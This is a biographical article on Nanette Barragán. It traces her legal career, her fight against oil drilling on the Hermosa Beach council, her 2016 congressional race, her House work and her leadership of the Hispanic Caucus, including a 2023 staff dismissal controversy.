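# Nanette Diaz Barragán: from Los Angeles attorney to US Representative for California

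## Education and legal career before elected office

Nanette Diaz Barragán is an American lawyer and Democratic politician who has represented California's 44th congressional district, centred on South Los Angeles and the Los Angeles harbour area, since January 2017. She previously served on the city council of Hermosa Beach, a small seaside city in Los Angeles County, from 2013 to 2015. In the House of Representatives, she has served on the Energy and Commerce Committee since 2019 and has chaired the Congressional Hispanic Caucus.

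The House has 435 voting members, each elected every two years by the voters of a single district. States redraw district boundaries, normally once a decade after the census, so a district can keep its number while its territory changes. When Barragán first ran, CA-44 included San Pedro, Wilmington, Carson, Compton, South Gate and Walnut Park, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Video from a previous election used as ammunition in hot House race* (2015).

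Much of a member's influence over legislation comes through standing committees, which are permanent panels with fixed subjects. A new bill goes first to the committee that covers its subject, which can hold hearings on it, rewrite it, send it to the full House or, as usually happens, let it die. Energy and Commerce handles health, energy, communications and much technology law. A caucus is a voluntary group of members who share a background or a cause. It has no formal power over bills, and its influence depends on how far its members act together. The Congressional Hispanic Caucus (CHC) consists of Hispanic Democratic members of Congress, who use it to coordinate positions, mainly on immigration and issues affecting Latino communities.

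California uses an unusual top-two primary for congressional elections. All the candidates for a seat appear on one ballot, and every voter may pick any of them, regardless of party. The two with the most votes go on to the November election, even if they belong to the same party. In 2015, 62% of registered voters in CA-44 were Democrats and 11% were Republicans, so a November contest between two Democrats was likely there, and Barragán won her seat in one.

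### UCLA, the White House and the NAACP

Barragán graduated from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2000 with a BA in political science and a public policy minor. Her degrees are the best-documented part of her early life because the universities themselves confirm them. UCLA Political Science's *Political Science alum among California’s newest members of Congress* (2016) gives the year of her BA, and USC Gould School of Law's *USC Gould Law Magazine Spring-Summer 2017* (2017) lists her among the law school's 2005 graduates. Information about most of the jobs she held around that time ultimately comes from Barragán herself.

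Barragán belonged to UCLA's Debate Union and credits it with helping to inspire her to go to law school, according to UCLA's alumna profile *Congresswoman Nanette Barragan*. The Los Angeles newspaper Our Weekly (2016) gave another, more practical reason: her parents, immigrants from Mexico, taught her to study for a career that would pay well.

Barragán's first political job was in Bill Clinton's White House, where she worked on outreach to African Americans in the Office of Public Liaison, which deals with organised groups outside government. Sources differ on when she held the job. In *About Nanette*, the Office of Nanette Barragán dates the start of her public service to the late 1990s. Barragán told a local reporter that she held the job while a student at UCLA, and said it was where she "realized people with my background could make a difference" (Stitt, 2015, *Hermosa Beach’s Nanette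 Barragan makes a run for Congress*). But Our Weekly reports that she applied for it during law school, through the careers centre at the University of Southern California.

That version cannot be right, because Clinton left office in January 2001. A full-time American law degree takes three years, so a 2005 graduate would have started in about 2002, and even a four-year course would have begun too late. The UCLA date is consistent with everything else.

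It is less clear how senior the job was. Her congressional office writes that she "steered" outreach efforts. *HB City Council Candidate*, a 2013 profile in the Hermosa Beach newspaper Easy Reader, describes her as a facilitator between the public and the president, while UCLA's profile mentions only the president and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. Our Weekly calls the job an internship. Barragán was an undergraduate in her early twenties, so she seems much more likely to have helped with outreach than to have directed it. "Internship" is probably the closest description, though Our Weekly got the years wrong and so isn't a very reliable source for the title either.

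None of those profiles cites a White House record. A campaign release, Barragán for Congress' *African American Community Leader and Former White House Official Robert “Ben” Johnson* (2015), provides some indirect support. Johnson, who had directed Clinton's Office on the President's Initiative for One America, endorsed Barragán's run for Congress. In the release she calls him "my mentor and champion" from her time in the administration. This is her own account, so it is weaker evidence than a supervisor's reference. Still, it would be risky for a candidate to invent a mentor and then announce his endorsement, so it is hard to doubt that she worked in the administration in some capacity.

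In 1999 Barragán worked for the NAACP in Washington on health policy, particularly racial disparities in health. Our Weekly says she also worked on racial profiling. It places her in the D.C. chapter, a local branch, while other biographical summaries place her in the Washington Bureau, which lobbies the federal government. Health policy work would suit the bureau better. Neither her congressional office nor Our Weekly cites anything from the NAACP, so the claim relies on her own account.

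Our Weekly also wrote that Barragán never planned a political career and fell into it at law school. That is hard to accept given her White House job and the three years she reportedly spent on the board of the Los Angeles County Young Democrats before law school. Vote Smart, which compiles candidates' biographies, lists the board seat without dates. She may still not have planned to run for office.

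### The foundation, law school and the externships

Between working in Washington and practising law, Barragán was executive director of the Fuller Foundation, later the Gillian S. Fuller Foundation, which gave money to nonprofits working on education, the environment and youth programmes. Its grantees included Heal the Bay, which campaigns for clean water in Santa Monica Bay, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, a national environmental organisation. Easy Reader reports that she took the post while earning her law degree. Other summaries say she started during college and left in 2003, which would put only the last year or so of the job in law school.

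Barragán later used her role at the foundation as a credential. When she ran for the city council in 2013, while oil drilling was being debated, she told Easy Reader that she had "a record of working with environmental organizations". That is a fair claim for a director of a grant-making foundation, but it does not mean that she had practised environmental law, and nothing in Vote Smart's list of her legal jobs suggests that she had specialised in it.

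Barragán earned her JD from USC's Gould School of Law in 2005 and served on its *Interdisciplinary Law Journal*. According to L.A. Weekly's *Oil drilling in Hermosa Beach pits neighbor against neighbor*, she worked her way through law school and took on "huge student loans".

Barragán also held three externships. Externs are students who work under supervision in a court, government office or nonprofit, usually for course credit instead of pay. In a judge's chambers, they mostly do legal research and draft memoranda. At a legal aid office, they can also work directly with clients.

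Barragán's first placement, in 2003, was with Justice Carlos Moreno of the California Supreme Court. In 2004 she went to the Los Angeles Legal Aid Foundation, where she helped self-represented workers file claims for unpaid overtime and missed meal breaks. Her third placement, in 2005, was at the US Attorney's Office for the Central District of California, the federal prosecutors for the Los Angeles region.

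Some biographies misplace her three externships. The Catt Center's *Nanette Diaz Barragán*, an entry in Iowa State University's archive of women's political speech, puts them "after law school" but dates them 2003, 2004 and 2005. By those dates, at least two came before she graduated. UCLA's profile places all three during her time at USC, which is consistent with the word "extern". A graduate who spends a year with a supreme court justice normally works as a law clerk, a paid and highly competitive job, so a reader who accepted the Catt Center's order could credit Barragán with something close to a clerkship.

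UCLA and Vote Smart both list the externships, so it is reasonably certain that she held them. Her work in the third is less certain. According to biographical summaries, she worked in the office's organised crime and terrorism section, assisting a trial team in a money-laundering case and helping to prosecute minor federal offences. The summaries cite no source for these details, which remain unsupported.

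### Ten years in private practice

Barragán practised law for ten years, according to her congressional office, which does not name her firms. Vote Smart lists three, without giving sources: Latham & Watkins from 2005 to 2009, Blank Rome from 2009 to 2010, and AlvaradoSmith from 2010 to 2015. UCLA's profile confirms Latham & Watkins and two other sources confirm AlvaradoSmith, but Vote Smart is the only source for her year at Blank Rome.

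Latham & Watkins, which began in Los Angeles, is now one of the largest law firms in the world and mainly serves big companies. Barragán's paid work there reportedly ranged from land use, which concerns what owners may build and where, to securities litigation, in which investors typically sue a company for misleading them. Her biographies focus on the work she did for free.

The longest piece of this work was a three-year asylum case for a mother and child from Guatemala, on which Barragán was the lead attorney. It ended in "withholding of removal", which bars the government from deporting a person to a particular country. To grant it, an immigration judge must find that the person would more likely than not be persecuted there because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group.

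Asylum covers the same five grounds as withholding but requires less proof: a "well-founded fear", which can exist even where persecution is well short of probable. A judge may refuse asylum as a matter of discretion, but must grant withholding to anyone who meets the test and is not barred from it. Withholding protected Barragán's clients from being returned to Guatemala, but it offered them a less secure future than asylum would have. It does not lead to permanent residence, and the government can still deport the person to another country that will accept them. A parent's grant also does not cover a child, so the mother and child would each have had to qualify.

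UCLA's profile supports the account of her leading role in the asylum case and its result. The clients' nationality and the three years come from less well-sourced summaries. This weaker sourcing shouldn't count against her, because the government keeps asylum files confidential, so outsiders can't normally look up the case.

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005, a few months after Barragán graduated. She and a Latham colleague flew to Biloxi, Mississippi, to help residents with insurance claims, again without charge. Such claims often depended on whether wind or floodwater had wrecked a house, because ordinary home insurance covered wind damage but not flood damage. UCLA's profile confirms the free insurance work but not the trip.

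Biographical summaries also describe Barragán as a Spanish-speaking adoption lawyer for low-income families. Our Weekly reported in 2016 that she gave free legal help to foster children with special needs.

Barragán also worked at AlvaradoSmith, which Stitt described as California's largest minority-owned law firm. Law360's docket listing, *Nanette B. Barragan (Los Angeles, CA)*, connects her to two federal property cases from this period, *Pineda v. Washington Mutual Bank*, dated June 2010, and *Wahl v. JPMorgan Chase Bank*, a foreclosure case dated July 2011. The listing does not show which side she represented. JPMorgan Chase had taken over Washington Mutual's banking business in 2008, so both cases may have involved the same bank. However, two cases are too few to tell whether the bank was a client of the firm or she represented homeowners.

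By 2013 she was specialising in employment law. Easy Reader called her a "business advocate and counselor", which suggests that her clients were employers. Nine years earlier, at the legal aid office, she had helped employees claim their wages.

According to Bold Progressives' *Nanette Barragán*, a campaign page soliciting donations when she ran for Congress, Barragán "dedicated her legal career to helping communities like her own". The page gives three examples: the Legal Aid Foundation, the NAACP and her work as a child advocate in adoptions. Her Legal Aid Foundation work was a student placement, and her NAACP work came before she started law school. Only the adoption work was part of her career as a lawyer, and she did it as a volunteer alongside a paid job.

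The strongest evidence for the claim would be the Guatemalan family, whom the page's examples leave out. Three years is a serious commitment for a junior lawyer at a firm like Latham, where paying clients demand much of her time. Even so, "dedicated" is too strong. The archival catalogue entry SNAC's *Barragán, Nanette, 1976-* quotes the official biographical directory of Congress, which describes the decade only as "lawyer, private practice". That is closer to the facts, since she was a litigator at commercial firms who did a good deal of free work on the side.

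### Voter protection in Florida, 2012

In 2012 Barragán took a leave of absence from her law firm (AlvaradoSmith, going by Vote Smart's dates) and moved to Florida to work on Barack Obama's re-election campaign. She joined the voter protection team. Campaigns use lawyers on these teams to make sure that eligible supporters can vote, typically by watching polling places, answering calls from people turned away by officials, and taking disputes to election authorities or to court.

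As director of out-of-state volunteer attorneys, Barragán recruited lawyers from around the country to help in Florida, where the legislature had cut the number of early-voting days from fourteen to eight the year before. Vote Smart lists the post under Organizing for America, the grassroots organisation that grew out of Obama's first presidential campaign, and UCLA's profile also places her on the voter protection team. Our Weekly reports that she worked on the 2008 campaign instead. She may have volunteered in that one as well, but Vote Smart lists only her job at Latham for 2008, and the simplest explanation is that the newspaper confused the two elections.

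Barragán bought a 1950s cottage in Hermosa Beach in 2008. According to L.A. Weekly, she learned in 2012 that the city council planned to ask voters whether to lift the city's long-standing ban on oil drilling beneath the bay.

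## The Hermosa Beach City Council and the 2016 election

### The drilling dispute

The ballot question came out of a lawsuit that Hermosa Beach seemed likely to lose. Voters had banned drilling in 1932, allowed it at two sites in 1984 and restored the ban in 1995, according to LA Weekly's *Hermosa Beach oil drilling measure goes down to defeat*. In 1992, the council had approved a lease that let Macpherson Oil drill at a slant from the city's maintenance yard to reserves under the seabed. The council halted the project in 1998, and Macpherson sued. The City of Hermosa Beach acknowledged in a later draft agreement that a court had found the 1995 ban to be a breach.

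Easy Reader's *Newsmaker 2013* reports that 25 of the 26 jurors in a mock trial, which lawyers use to gauge how a real jury might react, sided against the city. The average damages award was $254 million, more than six times the city's annual budget of about $40 million.

A settlement in 2012 removed that risk. E&B Natural Resources, a Bakersfield oil company, bought Macpherson's interest and gained the right to put its own drilling plan to the voters. If they rejected the plan, the city would owe E&B $17.5 million.

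E&B planned 34 wells on the 1.3-acre yard, 30 to produce oil and gas and four to inject water underground. The project would last 34 years. It would use an 87-foot rig about six blocks from the beach and could produce up to 8,000 barrels a day, according to KQED's *Hermosa Beach voters face tough choice* (2015).

Supporters mostly argued that drilling would bring the city money. E&B projected that the city could receive $627 million over 30 years, which could pay for schools, public safety and repairs. An independent analysis put the figure at about half that, and lower still if oil stayed near $50 a barrel. Even half would have averaged about $10 million a year, a quarter of the city's budget. Supporters could also cite the city's own health assessment, which, according to a summary by the Pew Charitable Trusts, found no substantial effect on residents' health except from a possible blowout,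 an uncontrolled release of oil or gas.

Opponents thought that exception mattered a great deal in a town of 20,000 people on 1.4 square miles. *Argument Against Measure O*, the official case against drilling by Savelli, Armato and colleagues, warned that a blowout could kill people and foul the beach. It also cited nine "significant unavoidable impacts" from the city's environmental report, including air pollution above official thresholds. As for the $17.5 million, a residents' finance committee concluded in December 2013 that refusing would not bankrupt the city, though it might reduce services. Approval would also have cost money at first, with $3.5 million owed to E&B and at least $10.8 million needed to move the yard.

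### The 2013 council election

Barragán ran for the council in November 2013 as an opponent of drilling. Seven candidates competed for three seats, and each voter could choose up to three. She came first with 2,138 votes, ahead of Carolyn Petty with 1,996 and Hany Fangary with 1,992, according to the City of Hermosa Beach's list of mayors and elections. About 42% of the 5,047 people who voted chose her. Some accounts give her 1,584 votes, or 17%, but that was the incomplete count on election night. The 17% is her share of all votes cast, not the share of voters who chose her.

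The result favored opponents of drilling, but drilling wasn't the only issue. Barragán and Fangary both campaigned against the project, while the two sitting members who ran, Jeff Duclos and Kit Bobko, stayed neutral out of respect for the settlement and lost. Petty came second after campaigning on the city's finances. Duclos missed third place so narrowly that his supporters paid for a partial recount, which changed the count by one vote.

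The location of Barragán's house nearly kept her out of the debate she had run to join. California's conflict-of-interest rules could bar an official from decisions affecting property within 500 feet of her own. Gary Brutsch, a former council member, estimated that she lived 367 feet from the yard. Just before the election, she replied that two experts had found her house was more than 500 feet away, but she gave no details about them, according to Easy Reader's *Measure B bounced by Hermosa Beach voters* (2013). By 2015 her answer had changed, and she told L.A. Weekly that she had found an exception for small towns that cut the distance to 300 feet. The second answer is more convincing because it holds even if Brutsch's estimate was correct.

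E&B then overstated the settlement's terms, arguing that they barred council members from criticising the project. The council could not take a collective position, but its members could speak for themselves.

### Measure O and who stopped the wells

On 3 March 2015, Hermosa Beach voters rejected Measure O, an oil drilling plan, by 5,968 votes to 1,538, or 79.5% to 20.5%. *About Nanette*, by the Office of Nanette Barragán, credits her with having "stopped a proposal to drill 34 oil and water injection wells". Strictly speaking, the voters stopped it, since only they could lift the drilling ban and the council never formally voted on the plan.

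Barragán was among the first to oppose E&B's drilling project publicly, in 2012, and she kept speaking against it from the council. After E&B showed her another of its drilling sites, in Huntington Beach, she went back twice uninvited, and the company's lawyers threatened a trespassing complaint. The Sierra Club, a national environmental organisation, gave her a political leadership award for her work on Measure O. Jacobs (2016), in *Greens taking sides as 2 young Dems slug it out*, describes her as the leader of a grass-roots group against the project.

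Five other people signed the official ballot argument against the measure with Barragán, including Greg Savelli, a former police chief who had lost to her in 2013, and Stacey Armato, who later won Barragán's council seat. Another resident, Jeff Cohn, filmed unpermitted drilling at the site in 2013, which led to a fine for E&B. The Surfrider Foundation, which campaigns to protect coasts, also worked against the measure.

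In June 2015, Rosenberg credited Barragán in the harbour-area newspaper Random Lengths News with moving the council from neutrality to open opposition to drilling. She may have had some influence, but Fangary was already against drilling when he joined. The other three declared their opposition only in the last few months before the vote, when they could probably tell which way voters were leaning.

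It is hard to show that Measure O would have passed without her. According to L.A. Weekly, most people had assumed that the ban would survive, and it did, by 4,430 votes. But E&B spent more than $2 million, and Barragán said it outspent her side by about 20 to 1. Her campaigning probably made the defeat heavier. It would be fairer to say she "helped lead the campaign that defeated it" than that she "stopped" it, which gives her credit that belongs to several thousand people.

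The victory also left the city owing $17.5 million. Barragán said the city had set aside nearly $7 million and could pay the rest at $800,000 a year. The city later agreed to pay E&B $1.5 million to end the 1992 lease and all the company's remaining claims, according to McDonald in *Settlement ends all E&B claims against Hermosa Beach*.

### Mayor pro tem, mayor and resignation

Barragán served as both mayor pro tem, the deputy who stands in for the mayor, and mayor of Hermosa Beach, though biographies differ on which post she held. The city's list shows her as mayor pro tem from 9 September 2014 and mayor from 23 June 2015. The council picks the mayor from its own members, usually for less than a year at a time.

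Barragán and Petty, elected on the same day in 2013, were the first women to win a council seat in 14 years, since Kathy Dunbabin in 1999. Some accounts incorrectly put the gap at 10 or 12 years. The 10-year figure, which appears in Barragán's official biography, probably counts from 2003, when Dunbabin left the council. The 12-year figure refers to the office of mayor. On becoming mayor, Barragán said she was the first woman to hold the post in 12 years and the city's first Latina mayor, according to Easy Reader's *Barragan to serve as Hermosa Beach mayor for a month*. The 12 years fits the city's list, which shows Dunbabin's term as mayor ending in September 2002.

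At the same meeting, Barragán announced that she would resign on 31 July 2015 to run for Congress. Some biographies say she left on that date, but the city records her resignation on 3 September. She stayed to help pass a ban on plastic bags, according to Easy Reader's *Barragan to stay on Hermosa city council until end of August*. The council had backed the ban by only 3 votes to 2 on 28 July, so losing a supporter could have left the vote tied. The final vote on 25 August was unanimous.

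Easy Reader reports that Petty took over as mayor on 1 August, but the city's list shows Barragán as mayor until she resigned. She therefore held the post for between five and ten weeks.

### The race for Janice Hahn's seat

Barragán entered the race for CA-44 on 14 April 2015, six weeks after the vote on Measure O. Stitt reported that she began considering a run after that vote. Janice Hahn, the Democrat who held the seat, was leaving to run for the Los Angeles County Board of Supervisors.

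Isadore Hall, a Democratic state senator, was the favourite. He had previously served on the Compton school board, on the Compton city council and in the State Assembly, and his entry persuaded most other prominent Democrats to stay out. Mapmakers had drawn the district under federal civil rights law to encourage the election of an African American, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hahn’s campaign tests her ties to black community* (2011). Hall is African American, but by 2016 about 70% of the district's residents were Latino, which gave Barragán an opening.

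Ballotpedia's *California's 44th Congressional District election, 2016* lists endorsements of Hall by the California Democratic Party and the Los Angeles County Federation of Labor, and its references include reports that Hahn and Governor Jerry Brown endorsed him. Barragán's support came largely from environmental, women's and Latino organisations. The Sierra Club and the League of Conservation Voters endorsed her, as did EMILY's List, which raises money for Democratic women who support abortion rights, and BOLD PAC, the CHC's fundraising arm. Several Latino members of Congress and the Los Angeles Times editorial board also supported her.

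By the end of March 2016, Hall had raised more than $865,000 and Barragán nearly $669,000. But over the whole race she raised $1.91 million to his $1.88 million, according to ProPublica's *California’s 44th District House Race*.

### Oil money and the move from the beach

Barragán's main charge was that Hall took money from oil companies and voted in their favor. A 2014 report by the government watchdog California Common Cause and the ACCE Institute, which works for low-income families, ranked him second among state legislators for oil and gas donations. He had received $80,600 from companies including Chevron and Exxon Mobil, and other counts put his total above $148,000. The charge mattered because the district had several large refineries and some of the worst port pollution in the country.

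In *The State of the Race, CA-44*, her campaign manager, Trujillo (2016), linked the donations to Hall's votes. He wrote that Hall had voted to let oil and gas companies hide which chemicals they pumped underground, had failed to vote for a bill protecting water supplies from drilling, and had opposed tougher penalties for air polluters. The Los Angeles Times editorial, which Barragán for Congress (2016) republished in full, added that Hall had not supported a moratorium on fracking, the injection of fluid at high pressure to release oil and gas from rock.

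Hall's campaign did not return Jacobs's calls, but Hall had a decent defence. The California League of Conservation Voters, which had endorsed Barragán, gave him a lifetime score of 80% and a latest annual score of 92%. He had voted for a major 2015 law expanding renewable energy, and he supported making polluters buy permits for their greenhouse gas emissions. The League's Mike Young replied that politicians seeking higher office often start voting well and "then they go back". The editorial board was also suspicious because Hall's votes had changed sharply after he reached the state senate in December 2014.

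The donations are well documented, but Trujillo's claim that Hall voted as he did "in exchange" for them is not, because companies also give to politicians who already agree with them. Hall's environmental scores don't clear him, though, because they average many bills, including some that oil companies may not have cared about, and his critics cited particular votes on drilling.

Hall's campaign portrayed Barragán as a newcomer from a rich beach town. In October 2015 it released an advertisement using a video from her council campaign, in which she said her dream of buying a home in Hermosa Beach had come true. His consultant told the Los Angeles Times that Hall "never left his community".

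Apart from the question of her address, Barragán had less experience in office than Hall, who had held elected office for 15 years and whose senate district covered almost the same area as CA-44. She had spent less than two years on a small city's council and left with more than two years of her term remaining. Easy Reader reported that Petty, who had served beside her throughout, endorsed Hall. Even the Los Angeles Times wrote in its editorial that Barragán had shown "sharp elbows and an impatience" on the council.

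Barragán replied that she was coming home. She had grown up in the area, had family in Wilmington and San Pedro, and moved to San Pedro for the race. Trujillo responded to the video more bluntly, saying, "A lot of people in the district dream about the beach." The editorial noted that federal law does not require House members to live in their districts.

Her account of where she grew up shifted a little. A 2013 profile in Easy Reader named Torrance, her congressional office says Harbor Gateway, and her campaign for Congress stressed Carson. These places are close together, and the campaign said she had gone to middle school, learned to swim and used the library in the Carson area. Her local roots seem real enough, but voters had to weigh them against Hall's much longer service.

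### From second place to Congress

Barragán told Jacobs before the primary that she was only trying to come second. The top two would advance, and she expected the higher turnout in November to help her. On 7 June 2016, Hall won 40,200 votes (40.1%) and Barragán 22,031 (22.0%) in a field of ten. Another Democrat, Armando Sotomayor, came third with 10,087 votes.

Five months later she beat Hall by 93,124 votes to 85,289, or 52.2% to 47.8%, according to the official count in the Los Angeles County Registrar-Recorder/County Clerk's *Election Statistics*. Both candidates were Democrats, and Roll Call's *Nanette Barragan Beats Challenger in California’s 44th District* (2016) noted that forecasters had rated the seat safe for their party.

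The vote totals bear out her plan. Hall won nearly twice as many votes as Barragán in the June primary, but turnout grew from about 100,000 voters then to 178,000 in November. Hall gained 45,089 votes over his primary total, while Barragán gained 71,093. She therefore won about 61% of the newly available votes, which came from people who had skipped the primary and from supporters of the eight eliminated candidates.

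Two of those candidates, the Democrat Marcus Musante and the Republican Christopher Castillo, endorsed her, according to Barragán for Congress. But they had won 6,017 votes between them, fewer than her winning margin of 7,835, so she would still have won if all of those voters had stayed at home.

Money probably helped more. Women Vote!, the outside-spending arm of EMILY's List, spent $679,000 on the race, all of it after the primary. This was about three-quarters of all outside spending. At least $133,000 of it must have gone toward opposing candidates, because the total spent on opposing candidates was more than the other groups spent altogether. Hall also had outside help, including mailings from the Cooperative of American Physicians, a doctors' group, but much less of it.

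Barragán's background may also have helped her more in November than in the primary, if the larger electorate included more of the district's Latino majority. The vote totals don't show who voted for whom, so they can't confirm this. The clearest explanation is that Hall began with a large lead among a small number of primary voters, and Barragán had the money and message to win over most of the other voters.

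## Work in Congress and leadership of the Hispanic Caucus

### Posts in the House

Barragán took office in January 2017 as a member of the minority party. Her fellow newcomers chose her as president of their freshman class for the 2017–2018 Congress. The class president has no formal power but speaks for the new members and has regular access to party leaders. She was also a regional whip, responsible for finding out what colleagues thought of coming legislation and reporting it to the leadership.

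In 2019, when Democrats took control of the House, Barragán joined the Energy and Commerce Committee, her most important post. According to her office, she was the first Latina to sit on it in ten years and the second ever. She serves on its subcommittees for Health, Energy, and Communications and Technology. Subcommittee members question witnesses and often get the first chance to amend a bill, before the full committee votes on it.

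By 2022 she also chaired the Homeland Security Committee's subcommittee on border security. As chair, she decided which hearings to hold, which gave her some control over what Congress looked into. She lost the chairmanship after Republicans won the House in November 2022, because the majority party holds every chairmanship.

Barragán has since become a co-chair of the House Democratic Steering and Policy Committee, a party body that recommends which Democrats should sit on which House committees. The party's House members then vote on its recommendations. As a co-chair, she can help colleagues who want seats on sought-after committees. She also has ties to Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, and was his lead nominator when he first ran for the job, according to her office's *Rep. Barragán Nominates Rep. Hakeem Jeffries to be the Next Minority Leader* (2022).

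### Ports, refineries and Medicare

Barragán's clearest legislative success concerns air pollution at ports. Diesel trucks, cranes and ships at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach pollute the air in Wilmington, San Pedro and other nearby communities. In 2020 she introduced the Climate Smart Ports Act, which would have provided $1 billion a year to help ports replace diesel machinery with equipment that produces no exhaust.

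The bill did not pass on its own. But the Inflation Reduction Act, the climate and health law that Democrats passed in August 2022 without Republican votes, provided $3 billion for the same purpose, equal to three years of the funding she had proposed. In October 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced how it would divide the money, including about $412 million for the Port of Los Angeles. Other Democrats had also wanted money for ports, so the programme was not hers alone, but she had set out the idea two years before it became law.

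Some objected to the cost. Dockworkers feared that ports would use the money to buy automated machines and cut jobs, so the 2022 law limited the grants to equipment that people operate and technology that people maintain. Paying only for zero-emission equipment also has a drawback, since a port could often clean up more machines for the same money by buying hybrids. However, hybrids would keep burning fuel beside people's homes for decades.

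Barragán has made much less progress toward banning hydrofluoric acid from oil refineries. Some refineries use it to make alkylate, a high-octane ingredient of gasoline. If a large amount escaped, it could form a toxic cloud that stays close to the ground and spreads into nearby neighbourhoods. Two refineries in the Los Angeles area, in Torrance and Wilmington, use the acid. An explosion at the Torrance refinery in 2015 threw heavy debris close to a tank of it.

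Refiners object that converting a plant can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The usual substitute, sulfuric acid, is also dangerous, and refineries need far more of it, so they would need more deliveries by road or rail. But sulfuric acid does not form the same kind of drifting cloud, so an accident would threaten far fewer people outside the plant. The safety case for a ban is therefore strong, but Congress has not passed one.

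On 30 April 2026 Barragán and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, announced a bill to give Medicare patients timely access to care, according to the Office of Rep. Nanette Barragán's *Press Releases*. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Bills of this kind usually raise concerns about cost, because faster access tends to mean Medicare pays for more treatment. Dunn's support helps greatly because Republicans control the House. If the bill has not become law when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will expire and Barragán will have to reintroduce it.

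Members of the minority party can rarely pass bills, so much of their work is letters, visits and public opposition. In May 2026 Barragán led California's House Democrats in asking the federal government to reverse a $1.1 billion freeze on home care funding. She also helped lead opposition to a new EPA rule, pressed the health secretary to widen access to glucose monitors, and inspected an immigration detention centre for families in Dilley, Texas.

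### Becoming chair of the Hispanic Caucus

Members of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus elected Barragán second vice-chair in November 2018, which made her third in line to run meetings, according to her office's *Rep. Barragán Elected Second Vice-Chair of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus* (2018). By 2022 she was the caucus's deputy chair. She also chaired the Congressional Hispanic Caucus Institute, an affiliated nonprofit that trains young Latino leaders and holds a large annual gala.

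The deputy usually becomes the next chair of the Hispanic Caucus. Contested races for chair are rare, according to The Hill's *New York’s Espaillat running unopposed for Hispanic Caucus chair*, and the last one had come after the 2020 election, when Raul Ruiz of California beat Veronica Escobar of Texas. Barragán still campaigned for the job. She doubled her dues to the caucus's BOLD PAC and supported Latino candidates in several states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A.’s Barragán seeks to lead the Congressional Hispanic Caucus* (2022).

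Barragán had support from different wings of the caucus. Pete Aguilar, then one of the House Democratic leaders, called her a "force of nature". Henry Cuellar, a Texas Democrat who opposes abortion rights, said she understood that members held different views.

On 15 December 2022, the Congressional Hispanic Caucus announced that it had elected Barragán, who ran unopposed, as its 25th chair. She said her priorities were a fairer immigration system, better access to healthcare, action on climate change and more Latinos in senior government jobs, according to HeySoCal's *Barragán voted chair of congressional Hispanic Caucus* (2022). The caucus was about to have 42 members, a record at the time.

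### The dismissal of the executive director

Barragán's term as caucus chair began badly. Three of the caucus's four political aides left in December and January, and the fourth left on 8 February 2023. The next day Barragán fired the executive director, Jacky Usyk, a month after the caucus had announced her hiring, according to The Hill's *Hispanic Caucus chair fires executive director; group’s staff down to zero*. The firing left the caucus with nobody on its active payroll.

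Usyk was an experienced aide who had worked for Senator Patty Murray's leadership office and for Tony Cárdenas, another CHC member. Wu and Diaz quoted an anonymous source in Politico that week who said Barragán had dismissed Usyk by email for "insubordination". Another anonymous source told The Washington Post that Barragán had disliked an email Usyk sent about the House and Senate schedules and dismissed her over it.

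Those two accounts could both be true, and if so the dismissal looks harsh. But Usyk declined to comment, and Barragán said she did not discuss "internal confidential personnel matters". Without either woman's version, it is hard to know whether the email was the whole cause or the last of several disagreements.

It was also unclear whether Barragán had the authority to fire Usyk. One of Politico's sources said the caucus's bylaws let the chair hire staff but were vaguer about dismissing them. Two others said she had consulted the House's lawyers first, which suggests she did not act purely on impulse.

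The Washington Times (2023) reported that members met virtually on 13 February to discuss Barragán's leadership and decided to keep her. Adriano Espaillat of New York, the deputy chair, would probably have replaced her. Some people worried that if he did, it would be the second time the caucus had passed over a Hispanic woman for the job.

Politico had described widespread anger, but two people told Semafor that only two or three members had called for her removal. The outcome fits the smaller number better. Members could also have been angry about the dismissal without wanting to replace their chair a month into her term.

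Barragán gave a fuller reply in Semafor's *Nanette Barragán looks to prove the doubters wrong as the Hispanic Caucus* (2023). She called the dismissal "a collective decision" made with the rest of the caucus and said that its work was continuing. She spoke in Los Angeles, where the caucus had just held a session on young people's mental health with the health secretary, Xavier Becerra.

Barragán's claim that the caucus was still working was fair. Her word "collective" is harder to accept, because members met four days after the dismissal to decide whether she should stay. She may have meant that she had consulted some of the caucus's other officers. Cárdenas, Usyk's former boss, defended the caucus by comparing it to a family that argues and then moves forward, but he did not say that Barragán had been right.

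### Her record as an employer

The dismissal drew so much attention because Barragán already had a reputation for being hard to work for. A dozen current and former congressional aides told Wu and Diaz that she was a strict boss who struggled to keep staff. Two people said party leaders had spoken to her about it during her first term. Several Democrats told Semafor they had heard complaints that she could be "emotionally abusive" to aides.

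Aides who criticise a member of Congress by name risk their careers, so their anonymity is understandable, but it makes their accounts difficult to check. Semafor's sources were also repeating what others had told them. The number of people who agreed is good evidence that she had this reputation, but much weaker evidence of how she treated anyone. The Hill noted that her fellow members liked and respected her, though they might have seen little of how she ran her office.

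LegiStorm, a company that tracks congressional staff, has measured turnover in her office. Its index, which excludes interns, fellows and part-time staff, weights departures by salary, so losing a chief of staff paid $150,000 counts as much as losing three assistants paid $50,000 each. A score of 1 would mean that an office had lost staff equal to its whole payroll in a year. The House average was 0.28 in 2021, up from 0.18 the year before, according to Axios' *House staffer turnover hit decades high in 2021* (2022).

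At the end of Barragán's first term, her office had the highest historical staff turnover of any sitting representative's office, Hetrick (2019) reported for LegiStorm in *GOPer leads House in worst 2018 staff turnover*. Two years later it ranked second, according to Hetrick (2021) in *A GOP rep had the worst staff turnover of 2020*.

Most news reports in 2023 used a different figure. The Hill and Politico both wrote that her office had the third-highest turnover of any House office from 2001 to 2021. She was in Congress for only the last five of those years, so that wording makes the record sound much longer than it was.

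It may also be a misreported ranking for 2021 alone. HillFaith's *STAFF NEWS*, a post on a site for congressional aides, quotes LegiStorm's list for that year, which puts Barragán third behind two Republicans, Devin Nunes and Victoria Spartz. The same LegiStorm report compared House turnover in 2021 with every year back to 2001, so a reporter could easily have confused the ranking with that comparison. The Washington Times also wrongly ranked her third for 2022. The Hill reported that she was not in the top ten that year.

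The historical rankings also disadvantage newer members. Eight of the ten representatives on the 2021 list had entered the House in 2017 or later. One or two bad years can skew a short record far more than one spanning decades. Turnover across the House had also been rising since about 2009, so newer members had served only when it was higher.

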